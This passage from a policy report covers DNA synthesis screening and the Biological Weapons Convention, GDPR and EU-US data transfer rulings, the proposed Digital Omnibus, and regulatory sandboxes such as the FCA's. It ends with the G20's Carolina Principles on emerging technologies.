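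The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy the machines back. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that privately funded laboratories do about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly, according to Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

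A later president could also rewrite the policy, as happened in 2025. As a remedy, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that Congress write the duty to screen into law and set up a procedure for agencies to update the technical guidance without new legislation. The Montreal Protocol similarly makes new duties hard to add and existing limits easy to tighten. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to private customers, but neither has passed.

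American rules matter abroad because the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want to sell there have to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a law covering the whole US market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. BGI, one of China's largest suppliers, already belongs to the IGSC even though China has no national screening rules.

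### Secret designs and divided orders

A sequence may be a customer's most valuable secret, so suppliers are reluctant to show it to anyone else. But a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees enough to become suspicious. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders at different companies. The US government rejected even a shared list of approved customers as impractical in 2010, partly because suppliers would have had to reveal their customers to one another.

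Privacy-preserving screening solves part of this problem. SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, encrypts both the order and the list of hazards. The list needs protection because anyone who could read it would have a guide to dangerous sequences. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. The supplier uses a public formula to turn each fragment x of the order into a number, H(x). It raises this number to a secret random power r and sends the result, H(x)ʳ, to the screening service. To the service, this looks like a random number.
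2. The service raises it to its own secret power k and returns H(x)ʳᵏ.
3. The supplier, which knows r, reverses that step and is left with H(x)ᵏ.
4. A database holds H(h)ᵏ for every known hazard h. If H(x)ᵏ is in the database, the fragment matches a hazard.

The numbers belong to a system of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy, but undoing it without knowing the power is infeasible. SecureDNA also splits k among several servers so that no single operator can use it alone.

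The service can tell which supplier is asking, roughly how long the order is and whether anything matched, but it cannot read a harmless design. The supplier still sees the whole sequence because it has to make the DNA. The method therefore protects privacy most on a benchtop machine, because the owner does not have to show the design to any company.

Encryption does not help to judge whether a customer is honest or to recognise a hazard missing from the database. It also cannot connect two halves of a divided order, because their encrypted forms have nothing visible in common. To connect them, suppliers would have to share some information about who ordered what. The new US policy has screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who could then notice the same buyer at several suppliers. But the authorities will not see parts of an order that no service flags,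 and Mehta and Hopkins point out that mistrust between the United States and China discourages sharing across borders.

An encrypted list is also hard for outsiders to check for mistakes, and customers have little recourse if a supplier refuses their order. When commenters asked for an appeals procedure in 2010, the US government declined because suppliers can already refuse orders for many reasons.

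Secrecy about which suppliers screen well may be useful. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers are careless (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a 72% chance of detection (0.8 × 0.9). That is above the one-half needed to deter cheating in the example of two rivals, though a terrorist may not calculate like a government. That chance falls if the attacker knows which suppliers to avoid. Yet the US government will publish a list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, because researchers need to know where they may buy.

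### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975. Its nearly 190 members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. Like the chemical treaty, it defines a weapon by its purpose. It covers any microbe or toxin, whatever its origin, of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. The ban therefore already covers a virus made from mail-order DNA if it is intended as a weapon. Members must also prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons, and screening DNA orders is one way to do so.

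The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After joining, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, with the same risk of a veto as in nuclear cases. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

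Between 1995 and 2001 negotiators drafted a protocol that would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Both objections had some force, because a few living cells can grow into a dangerous quantity within days. Inspectors therefore cannot count biological material as they count plutonium, and would need very intrusive access to find a hidden programme. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder, and that no treaty offers certainty. Other governments chose not to go ahead without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed.

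The treaty's secretariat in Geneva has about four staff, compared with about 500 at the OPCW. Members have agreed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but little more than half do.

In December 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to discuss verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a scientific advisory body and a system for international cooperation. It also missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The convention's next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

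President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no details. Any such system would need reliable data about laboratories, which many governments do not provide even in their annual reports.

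## European data protection law and transfers to the United States

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It has applied since May 2018 to companies and public bodies in the EU, and to foreign companies that sell to people there or track their behaviour. Inspectors, scientists and DNA suppliers all rely on information from others, and the GDPR governs how it is shared when it concerns people. The law can help governments and companies cooperate, because they share data more readily with a recipient who has to protect it. It can also halt cooperation suddenly. European judges have twice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States.

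### Broad standards and fixed rights

Five parts of the law matter most here.

- **Purpose limitation.** An organisation must say why it is collecting data and may not later use them for something incompatible. A clinic that takes phone numbers to confirm appointments cannot sell them to an insurer.
- **Minimisation.** It may collect only what that purpose requires, and must delete the data once it no longer needs them.
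- **A legal ground.** This may be the person's consent, a contract, a legal duty, or the organisation's own "legitimate interest", provided the person's rights do not outweigh it.
- **Individual rights.** People can see, correct and sometimes delete their data, or object to their use. The organisation normally has a month to answer.
- **The test for sending data abroad.** Data can flow freely to a country if the European Commission decides that it protects them to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Otherwise the sender usually needs a special contract with the recipient.

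Words such as "necessary" and "legitimate" let authorities apply the law to products that nobody foresaw when the EU adopted it in 2016. In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, without needing a vote in parliament. OpenAI withdrew the service, added an age check and a form for objections, and returned after four weeks. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took less than four months to answer an Irish request for advice on when companies may train AI on personal data without consent.

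This flexibility makes the law less certain, because a company may learn what "necessary" means only when an authority or a court disagrees with it. Other parts of the law are much more rigid. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection, access to one's own data and supervision by an independent authority. The Charter has the same rank as the EU treaties, so an ordinary law cannot override it, and judges can use it to strike down an arrangement even if every government involved wants to keep it.

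### Two rulings and three arrangements

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies were collecting data held by Facebook, Google and other companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the data protection authority in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters. Facebook was sending his data to the United States under Safe Harbour, a scheme in which companies promised to follow European principles. The Irish authority rejected the complaint because the European Commission had already approved the scheme. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national authorities must examine such complaints, and struck down Safe Harbour. It held that giving a government general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life.

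The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years, until the court struck it down in July 2020 (Wery, 2020, *Le privacy shield est annulé par la Cour de justice !*). The court found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the new ombudsperson for complaints could not give intelligence agencies binding orders. Companies could keep using standard contracts, but had to check whether US law would allow the recipient to honour them.

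| | Safe Harbour | Privacy Shield | Data Privacy Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2000–2015 | 2016–2020 | Since July 2023 |
| US promise about surveillance | None. National security overrode the companies' promises | Written assurances, and six permitted purposes for using data collected in bulk | Surveillance only where necessary and proportionate, for listed purposes |
| Who could check for Europeans | Nobody | An ombudsperson in the State Department | A special review court, with a privacy board reviewing the system |

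The current framework rests on President Biden's executive order of October 2022, which also sets conditions for the European side. The order offers redress only to people from places that the US attorney general has approved, and the attorney general can withdraw that approval. One condition of approval is that a place's own laws protect Americans' data from excessive surveillance. The EU itself could not fully guarantee this, because its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the attorney general looked at national laws.

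European law helped to win a concession that diplomacy alone had not. The United States had offered Europeans no remedy against surveillance, but it created a court for their complaints, largely because its companies wanted the data. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the Data Privacy Framework by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

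But for about 45 of the 93 months between October 2015 and July 2023, there was no general arrangement for transfers to the United States. The Commission itself broke the rules during one of these gaps. Its conference website let a German visitor log in through Facebook, which sent his internet address to the United States. In January 2025 the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, awarded him €400 (Wery, 2025, *L'arroseur arrosé*). Small businesses had little hope of avoiding unlawful transfers when the Commission had failed to do so.

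### Who can check a promise about spying

A European who suspects illegal American surveillance can use this procedure:

1. The person complains to a national data protection authority, which forwards the complaint to Washington.
2. An official in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies investigates.
3. The complainant or an agency can ask the Data Protection Review Court to look again. Its judges come from outside the government, and a special advocate with access to the secret file argues the complainant's side.
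4. The complainant receives a standard reply stating that the court either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The reply does not reveal whether any surveillance took place.

This secrecy is understandable, but it prevents complainants from judging whether the system works. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can measure uranium themselves, European officials cannot search American intelligence databases. They therefore rely heavily on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American body with access to secret material. The board was meant to review the complaints procedure every year and publish what it could. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer issue reports in its own name.

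Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, had already asked the General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, as Wery (2025) reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*. It held that the review court's judges were sufficiently protected from removal and that reviewing bulk collection afterwards was enough. It assessed the framework as of July 2023, when the Commission approved it, so it did not consider the damage to the privacy board in 2025. The Commission has a continuing duty to respond to such changes and can suspend the framework.

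Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026. The court has allowed Microsoft to support the Commission in the case, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

A separate threat to the framework emerged in mid-2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal, without cause, of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the promises that American companies make under the framework. The European Commission's decision approving the framework relied on the FTC's independence, including the rule that a president could remove its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the framework. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, gives its view in *US Supreme Court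 just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), and Schrems is preparing a third challenge.

Duball reports that American and European officials told a conference in November that little had changed. They pointed out that the FTC can still enforce the law, that most complaints never reach it, and that the ruling concerns commercial promises more than government surveillance. This is a fair reading of the ruling, but the review court's judges are no better protected than the FTC was. Their protection comes from an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, which a president and an attorney general can change without Congress. The US government can therefore adapt or undo the framework quickly, and the Europeans who rely on it have no vote in the decision.

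### Following one complaint

Inside the EU, the problem is mostly regulators' capacity. A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its European headquarters. Other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and its ruling binds the lead authority. Having a lead authority spares companies from answering to 27 countries at once, but it also makes Ireland's regulator the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many others. Italy could act quickly and alone against ChatGPT because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time.

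On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed a complaint against Facebook on behalf of an Austrian user. Facebook had written personalised advertising into its terms of service, so users had to accept it or leave.

| Date | Step | Months since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | noyb complains in Austria, which passes the case to Ireland | 0 |
| October 2021 | Ireland accepts Facebook's legal argument in its draft, but proposes a fine of €28–36 million for poor transparency | About 40 |
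| December 2022 | After objections from other authorities, the Board rejects Facebook's argument and tells Ireland to raise the fine | 54 |
| 31 December 2022 | Ireland fines Meta, Facebook's owner, €210 million | 55 |

The objections led to a fine about six times the top of Ireland's range, so the other authorities provided a real check. But the fine was only about 0.2% of Meta's annual revenue, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Meta moved to a different legal ground and began asking European users for consent only in November 2023, five and a half years after the complaint. Those who refused had to pay for a version without advertising, which started a new dispute.

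Schrems' original complaint about transfers took even longer, almost ten years, to produce a penalty. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States under standard contracts. The regulator had not wanted to impose any fine, but the Board overruled it. Less than two months later, the new framework made such transfers lawful again.

Ireland's data protection authority had about 210 staff and a budget of €26 million in 2023. Meta's revenue that year was roughly $135 billion, so it took in its regulator's annual budget in less than two hours. France's authority had almost 290 staff on a similar budget, and Germany's federal and state authorities together had more than 1,000, but neither country leads many of the largest cases. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.9 billion in GDPR fines up to January 2025, of which Ireland had imposed €3.5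 billion. Ireland had collected less than 1% of that amount, mainly because companies need not pay while they appeal.

A regulation the EU adopted in November 2025 sets deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027 the lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Under a simplified procedure it will have 12 months. Under these deadlines, Ireland would have had to finish its draft decision on Facebook at least a year earlier. However, the regulation does not provide more investigators, and appeals will still be slow.

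### What the law costs companies

Most economic studies find that the GDPR reduced the use of data and imposed costs, at least in its first years. They usually compare European companies with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and attribute any difference in how the two groups changed to the law. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) used this method and found that the number of investment deals in young technology companies in the EU fell by roughly a quarter relative to the United States. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) examined cloud computing and found that, two years after the law took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data than comparable American ones and doing 15% less computation.

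*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The study mainly compares the store before and after the law, so other changes, such as Google's removal of poor apps, could explain part of the drop.

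The GDPR may also have strengthened the largest companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) covers more than 27,000 websites. A week after the law took effect, these sites were using 15% fewer outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They tended to keep Google and drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018 the number of suppliers they used had recovered, possibly because they had seen that few authorities were imposing penalties.

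These findings justify concern about the cost to small firms, but they don't show that the law does more harm than good. Storing less data is one of the GDPR's aims, and none of these studies puts a value on the privacy people gained. American companies are also an imperfect comparison, since many of them serve Europeans and have to obey the GDPR too.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the source of Europe's cookie banners. The Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their negotiating position in the Council, which legislates together with the European Parliament.

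| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower, so that coded data may not count for a company that cannot identify the people | Unchanged, with new rules and guidance on coded data |
| Training AI | Companies may rely on their legitimate interest | Same approach, with a reference to the existing right to object |
| Cookies | Websites must respect a choice made once in the browser | No browser setting, but more cookies need no consent |
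| Reporting data breaches and cyber incidents | One EU portal | National portals |

If a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the records to an AI company, the GDPR might no longer apply to the company's copy under the Commission's proposed definition of personal data. The Commission presents this as a clarification of existing case law, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU Digital Omnibus package*, and the Court of Justice did rule in September 2025 that coded data are not always personal for every recipient. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, replied that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as quoted in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and the member states sided with him.

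Critics have had less success on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" because it would let companies train AI on decades of messages and posts without asking, including those of people who were never their customers. The group expects American companies to benefit most, since they have the most data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, considers the legal basis doubtful. Supporters can answer that authorities already accept legitimate interest as a basis for some AI training, and that a clear rule would replace 27 national interpretations. But the usual test weighs a company's interest against people's rights in each case, and a general presumption in favour of AI would save time by deciding much of that question in advance.

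The EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, sets out its broader argument in *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation*. Eva Maydell, one of its members, says that "every euro spent ticking a box is a euro not spent on innovation". In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon agrees that the rules have become too complicated, but finds that only a few of the proposed data provisions would simplify them and that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

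Another change would let organisations refuse or charge for people's requests to see their own data if the purpose is unrelated to data protection, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. This would protect a small firm from someone who demands files only to harass it, but it could also stop legitimate uses. For example, Uber drivers have requested their data to defend their rights at work, as Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* when reporting a trade-union institute's study of the proposal.

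The Commission chose a fast procedure and did not carry out a full impact assessment, but the proposal has still moved slowly. In June 2026 Germany and seven other countries asked for more time (AAVIT, *Digital Omnibus*), and in October Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl reports that one of Germany's complaints was the missing assessment. In Parliament, a draft report from the civil liberties committee would delete several of the measures that make compliance easier (Tar, 2026, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone (noyb, 2026, *Ranking*).

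The choice of negotiators has also caused mistrust. In a letter published in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), transparency campaigners objected to the industry committee's choice of Aura Salla, a former Meta lobbyist, to lead its work on the proposal. Her old job makes the result harder for opponents to accept, though it does not prove that she would favour Meta.

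Parliament had planned to settle its position in February 2027, but *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that divisions within the EPP have since paused Parliament's talks. Parliament did approve the companion changes to the EU's AI rules in June 2026. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the federation also complains that the Council has retreated from simplification. The GDPR was a compromise that took four years to negotiate, and Parliament's research service warns that simplification could upset a "fragile equilibrium" (EPRS, 2026). Even a modest change reopens old arguments, which helps explain why authorities and courts adapt the law more often than legislators do.

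### When overseers need the data

Regulators need records about a technology's users to learn how people misuse it, but privacy law requires companies to limit those records. In December 2020 the ePrivacy rules began to cover online messaging. Facebook then stopped scanning European users' messages for images of child abuse, because scanning was no longer clearly legal. Over the next 18 weeks, the American centre that collects reports of such abuse received 58% fewer from the EU. Some of the missing reports would have been duplicates or mistakes, but nobody had intended to lose the rest. Legislators passed a temporary exception in July 2021.

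Privacy law allows this kind of oversight. The GDPR lets companies process data when a law requires it, so legislators can order companies to keep and report specified records, but not to keep everything. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down an EU directive that made telecommunications companies store records of everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. A duty to report serious AI incidents would be much easier to defend if the law specified which events to report, limited how long companies keep the records, and restricted who can read them.

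Removing names from such reports solves only part of the problem. A regulator cannot tell whether one person tried to misuse ten AI services unless the records share some identifier, and that identifier would also make innocent users easier to track. The same problem arises when someone divides a DNA order among several suppliers.

The Omnibus could reduce the information that data protection authorities receive. Companies must currently report a data breach to the authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission wants to limit this duty to serious breaches, which would spare understaffed authorities many trivial reports. But each company would then decide whether its own breach was serious before anyone else had seen the facts.

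## Regulatory sandboxes and the agile governance programme

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a new product under relaxed or tailored rules. It lets a regulator learn about a technology before anyone rewrites the law, which postpones the kind of dispute that has slowed changes to the GDPR. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in June 2016, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. Ten years later, ministers from the G20 group of large economies endorsed sandboxes for emerging technologies in general. There is some evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money, but very little on whether they make products safer.

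### The FCA's trial

A company normally needs the FCA's permission to sell a regulated financial product. Getting it can cost a start-up a lot of money before it knows whether anyone wants the product. The solution in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) was to give firms a smaller permission for a smaller activity. The current procedure, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, works roughly like this:

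1. The firm has to show that its product falls within the FCA's remit, is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, is ready to test and needs the regulator's support. Staff aim to turn away unsuitable applications within two to three weeks. A panel of senior officials decides on the rest, normally within another 8 to 12 weeks.
2. An unlicensed firm applies for a restricted licence that covers only the test. For a licensed firm, the FCA can explain how its rules apply, promise not to take action over the test, or waive some of its own rules.
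3. The firm and its FCA case officer agree on a time limit, a maximum number of customers or transactions, protection for those customers, and a plan for closing the test early.
4. The test normally lasts about six months.
5. The firm leaves the sandbox and reports its results within three months. If it wants to sell the product widely, it has to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence.

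The safeguards depend on the product. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a company that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value, interest-free. The FCA made the company hold extra capital in case the houses did not sell. Another firm tested automated financial advice. Its customers received their reports immediately, but the firm told them not to act until a human adviser had confirmed the advice was suitable.

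In the first year 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 reached testing. Some of the others could not find business partners, and banks refused to open accounts for several firms. Start-ups that wanted to issue their own insurance generally could not meet the normal requirements for insurers, which still applied in the sandbox.

Customers can still complain to the financial ombudsman and claim from the national compensation scheme if these cover the product. But the FCA acknowledged in 2015 that waiving a rule might make it harder for customers to sue. It was also willing to consider tests on people who did not know they were taking part, if the other safeguards were strong enough.

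### Did the sandbox help firms?

Sandbox firms tend to do well, but the FCA chose them because they looked promising. By mid-2019 it had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. The accepted firms might have done well even without the sandbox, a problem researchers call selection bias.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, reduced it by comparing firms that the FCA had accepted at different times. Five groups entered between November 2016 and April 2019, so the researchers could use the later groups to estimate how the earlier ones might have done without the sandbox. They followed 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019 and controlled for lasting differences between firms and for market-wide changes.

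In the two years after entry, firms each raised about 15%, or roughly $700,000, more capital than firms that had yet to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. If that increase lasted for two years and each quarter were independent, the chance of raising money at least once in that time would rise from about 40% to 54%. The 15% figure is less reliable because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters and the study's main method of calculating percentages is sensitive to large numbers of zeros, although other methods gave similar results.

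The FCA's involvement seems to have reassured investors. The gains were larger for small and young firms, and more of the new money came from foreign investors and from investors new to the firm. Firms whose chief executive already knew financial law gained less, presumably because they needed the FCA's advice less.

The timing could still be misleading, because a firm may enter the sandbox just as its product is nearly ready, when it would be looking for investors anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found little connection between a firm's entry date and characteristics such as its age, but they accept that entry was not random.

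Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, are more doubtful. They matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 others from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms raised money in 17% of quarters and the others in 13%. But the sandbox firms raised money less often after they entered (16% of quarters) than before (20%). Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the FCA mainly picked stronger companies.

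With so few firms, however, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Adjusted for age, location and other differences, the estimated change after entry is about −0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±7 points. An increase of 3.1 points is well within that range, so the two studies are less contradictory than they look.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups appeared in an industry about six months after one of its firms entered the sandbox. Competitors may have copied an approach that the FCA had already accepted. The researchers checked nine time gaps and saw a clear effect in only a few, so this result needs confirmation.

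Critics complain that sandboxes favour the firms they admit. If investors treat admission as an endorsement, a rejected rival is at a disadvantage even if its product is just as good. The FCA replies that it publishes its criteria and warns applicants not to apply for the sake of an endorsement. But it does not name the firms it rejects, offers no appeal, and gives no detailed feedback to those it rejects at the first stage. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it applies the criteria consistently. Drawing lots among qualified applicants would be fairer, and would also give researchers a much better comparison between firms that were admitted and firms that weren't.

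### Safety is harder to test

By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms that Cornelli and colleagues studied were still operating, compared with 60% of similar firms outside the sandbox. But a company can survive while its customers lose money. Neither study counted customers' losses or complaints, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but this does not show how customers fared.

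A small trial is also bad at finding rare dangers. Suppose a product has a fault that seriously harms one customer in a thousand. In a test with 500 customers, the chance that nobody is harmed is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The firm would probably pass the test, and could then harm about a thousand people if it sold the product to a million. But the small scale limits the harm during the trial, which is often reason enough to run one.

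In finance, most losses from a sandbox trial fall on customers or the firm, and money can compensate them. A DNA synthesizer or a powerful AI model could injure people who never took part in the trial. Limiting the number of customers would give those people little protection if one customer had bad intentions or somebody copied the model. A sandbox could still test particular safeguards, such as software that screens for disguised DNA orders, but testing the dangerous capability itself requires physical or digital containment.

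Another objection is that officials in a sandbox grant exemptions that no legislature has voted for. The FCA has a good reply, which is that Parliament gave it the power to waive its own rules and set conditions. It can waive a rule only if the rule is unduly burdensome or fails to serve its purpose in the particular case, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law, which still applied in Britain at the time. The short time limit on trials also makes it harder for an exemption to become permanent.

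Other proposals are looser. A bill that US senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules. The exemptions could be renewed for up to ten years in total, which is a long time for an experiment, especially in AI.

### From a sandbox to a programme

The World Economic Forum developed such experiments into a general theory of government, publishing a paper on "agile governance" in 2018 and a toolkit for regulators in 2020. In *It's time we embrace an agile approach to regulating AI*, Ng and Prestes define agile governance as "adaptive, human-centered policy that is inclusive and sustainable". Few people would object to that definition, but it gives regulators little practical guidance.

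Japan's economy ministry was more specific in its "Governance Innovation" reports, which began in 2020. It wanted laws to set goals and let companies choose the means, as long as they could explain and demonstrate their results. For example, a law might set a safety level for a chemical plant and let the operator show that sensors achieve it, instead of requiring a yearly visit by an engineer as an older law would. The second report, in 2021, described a continuous cycle in which governments, companies and citizens evaluate the results and revise both the methods and the goals.

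In late 2020 Britain, Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Agile Nations charter, a promise to cooperate on rules for new technologies. In October 2021 the OECD recommended that governments review rules throughout their life, look ahead for new risks, and coordinate across agencies and borders. Neither the charter nor the recommendation is binding. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, obliges member states to provide AI sandboxes. Chinese officials have also adopted the phrase "agile governance", but for a very different system.

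The programme has also become more ambitious. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga call for software that monitors AI systems continuously, because systems can change after release. This is a sensible answer to a weakness of one-off tests. But Banifatemi works for the technology company Cognizant, and the article presents a Cognizant product as an example of what is needed. Regulators that depend on such tools would need enough expertise of their own to tell whether the tools work.

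### Britain's AI policy and its regulators

Britain's approach to AI shows how much expertise agile regulation requires. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, such as the FCA for finance and Ofcom for communications. In 2022 the government asked these regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to prefer guidance to new duties. A 2023 white paper gave them five common principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, without making them law.

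The FCA already understands lending and can punish lenders, so it doesn't need a new statute to act when a bank uses AI to mistreat borrowers. But several regulators may oversee the same system. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the FCA is responsible for the treatment of customers, the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination. The government itself warned in 2021 of contradictory approaches and overlapping duties. Four regulators, including the FCA, have set up a forum to coordinate their work.

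Flexible rules also need more expert staff than rigid ones. An inspector can enforce a detailed rule with a checklist, but to enforce "fairness" they have to work out what it means for each system and then examine the system well enough to judge it. The FCA is better equipped for this than most regulators, with about 5,000 staff and income from fees on the firms it regulates. Even so, it warned in 2015 that tailoring requirements to each sandbox firm could take a lot of resources. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has only about 200 staff for all its work.

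Ng and Prestes note that a parliamentary committee questioned in 2023 whether regulators had the capacity to apply the government's principles. The following year the government announced £10 million for regulators, which the committee called "clearly insufficient". Split equally among Britain's roughly 90 regulators, that would be about £110,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for a year.

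The largest gap is that a general-purpose AI model does not belong to any one sector, and more staff would not fill it. A regulator can act against a bank that misuses a model but may have no authority over the company that trained it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests such models but cannot regulate them. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

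### The wording of the Carolina Principles

On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, which the United States had proposed. Much of the text resembles the FCA's approach and the OECD's recommendation.

| Subject | What ministers "aim to" do | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Provide supervised trials and exemptions from selected rules | Only "where appropriate", with risk management, and as the law permits |
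| Existing rules | Apply each sector's rules to new technologies | Only "where appropriate" |
| New rules | Restrict them to problems that existing law cannot adequately address | No test for deciding when existing law is inadequate |
| Standards | Specify results and let companies choose the method | Attention to risks and opportunities "where appropriate" |
| Revision | Update rules that no longer suit the technology in use | No date or schedule |

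The principles are not binding, and each member keeps full control over its own policy. Ministers want rules to be both stable and adaptable, but do not say which should take priority when the two conflict. The text favours speed in one respect, since it lists "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" among the things governments should consider, but not the cost of adopting a dangerous technology too soon.

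The principles never mention AI by name and contain no clause against creating new regulators, although several press accounts say they oppose new AI regulators. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, says the principles call on countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". 陳 (2026), in *美國白宮科技政策辦公室（OSTP）與商務部主導提出的《新興技術卡羅萊納原則》*, likewise lists opposition to new AI regulators as part of their core content. The G20 (2026) discusses AI at length in the accompanying ministerial statement, but does not discourage new regulators there either.

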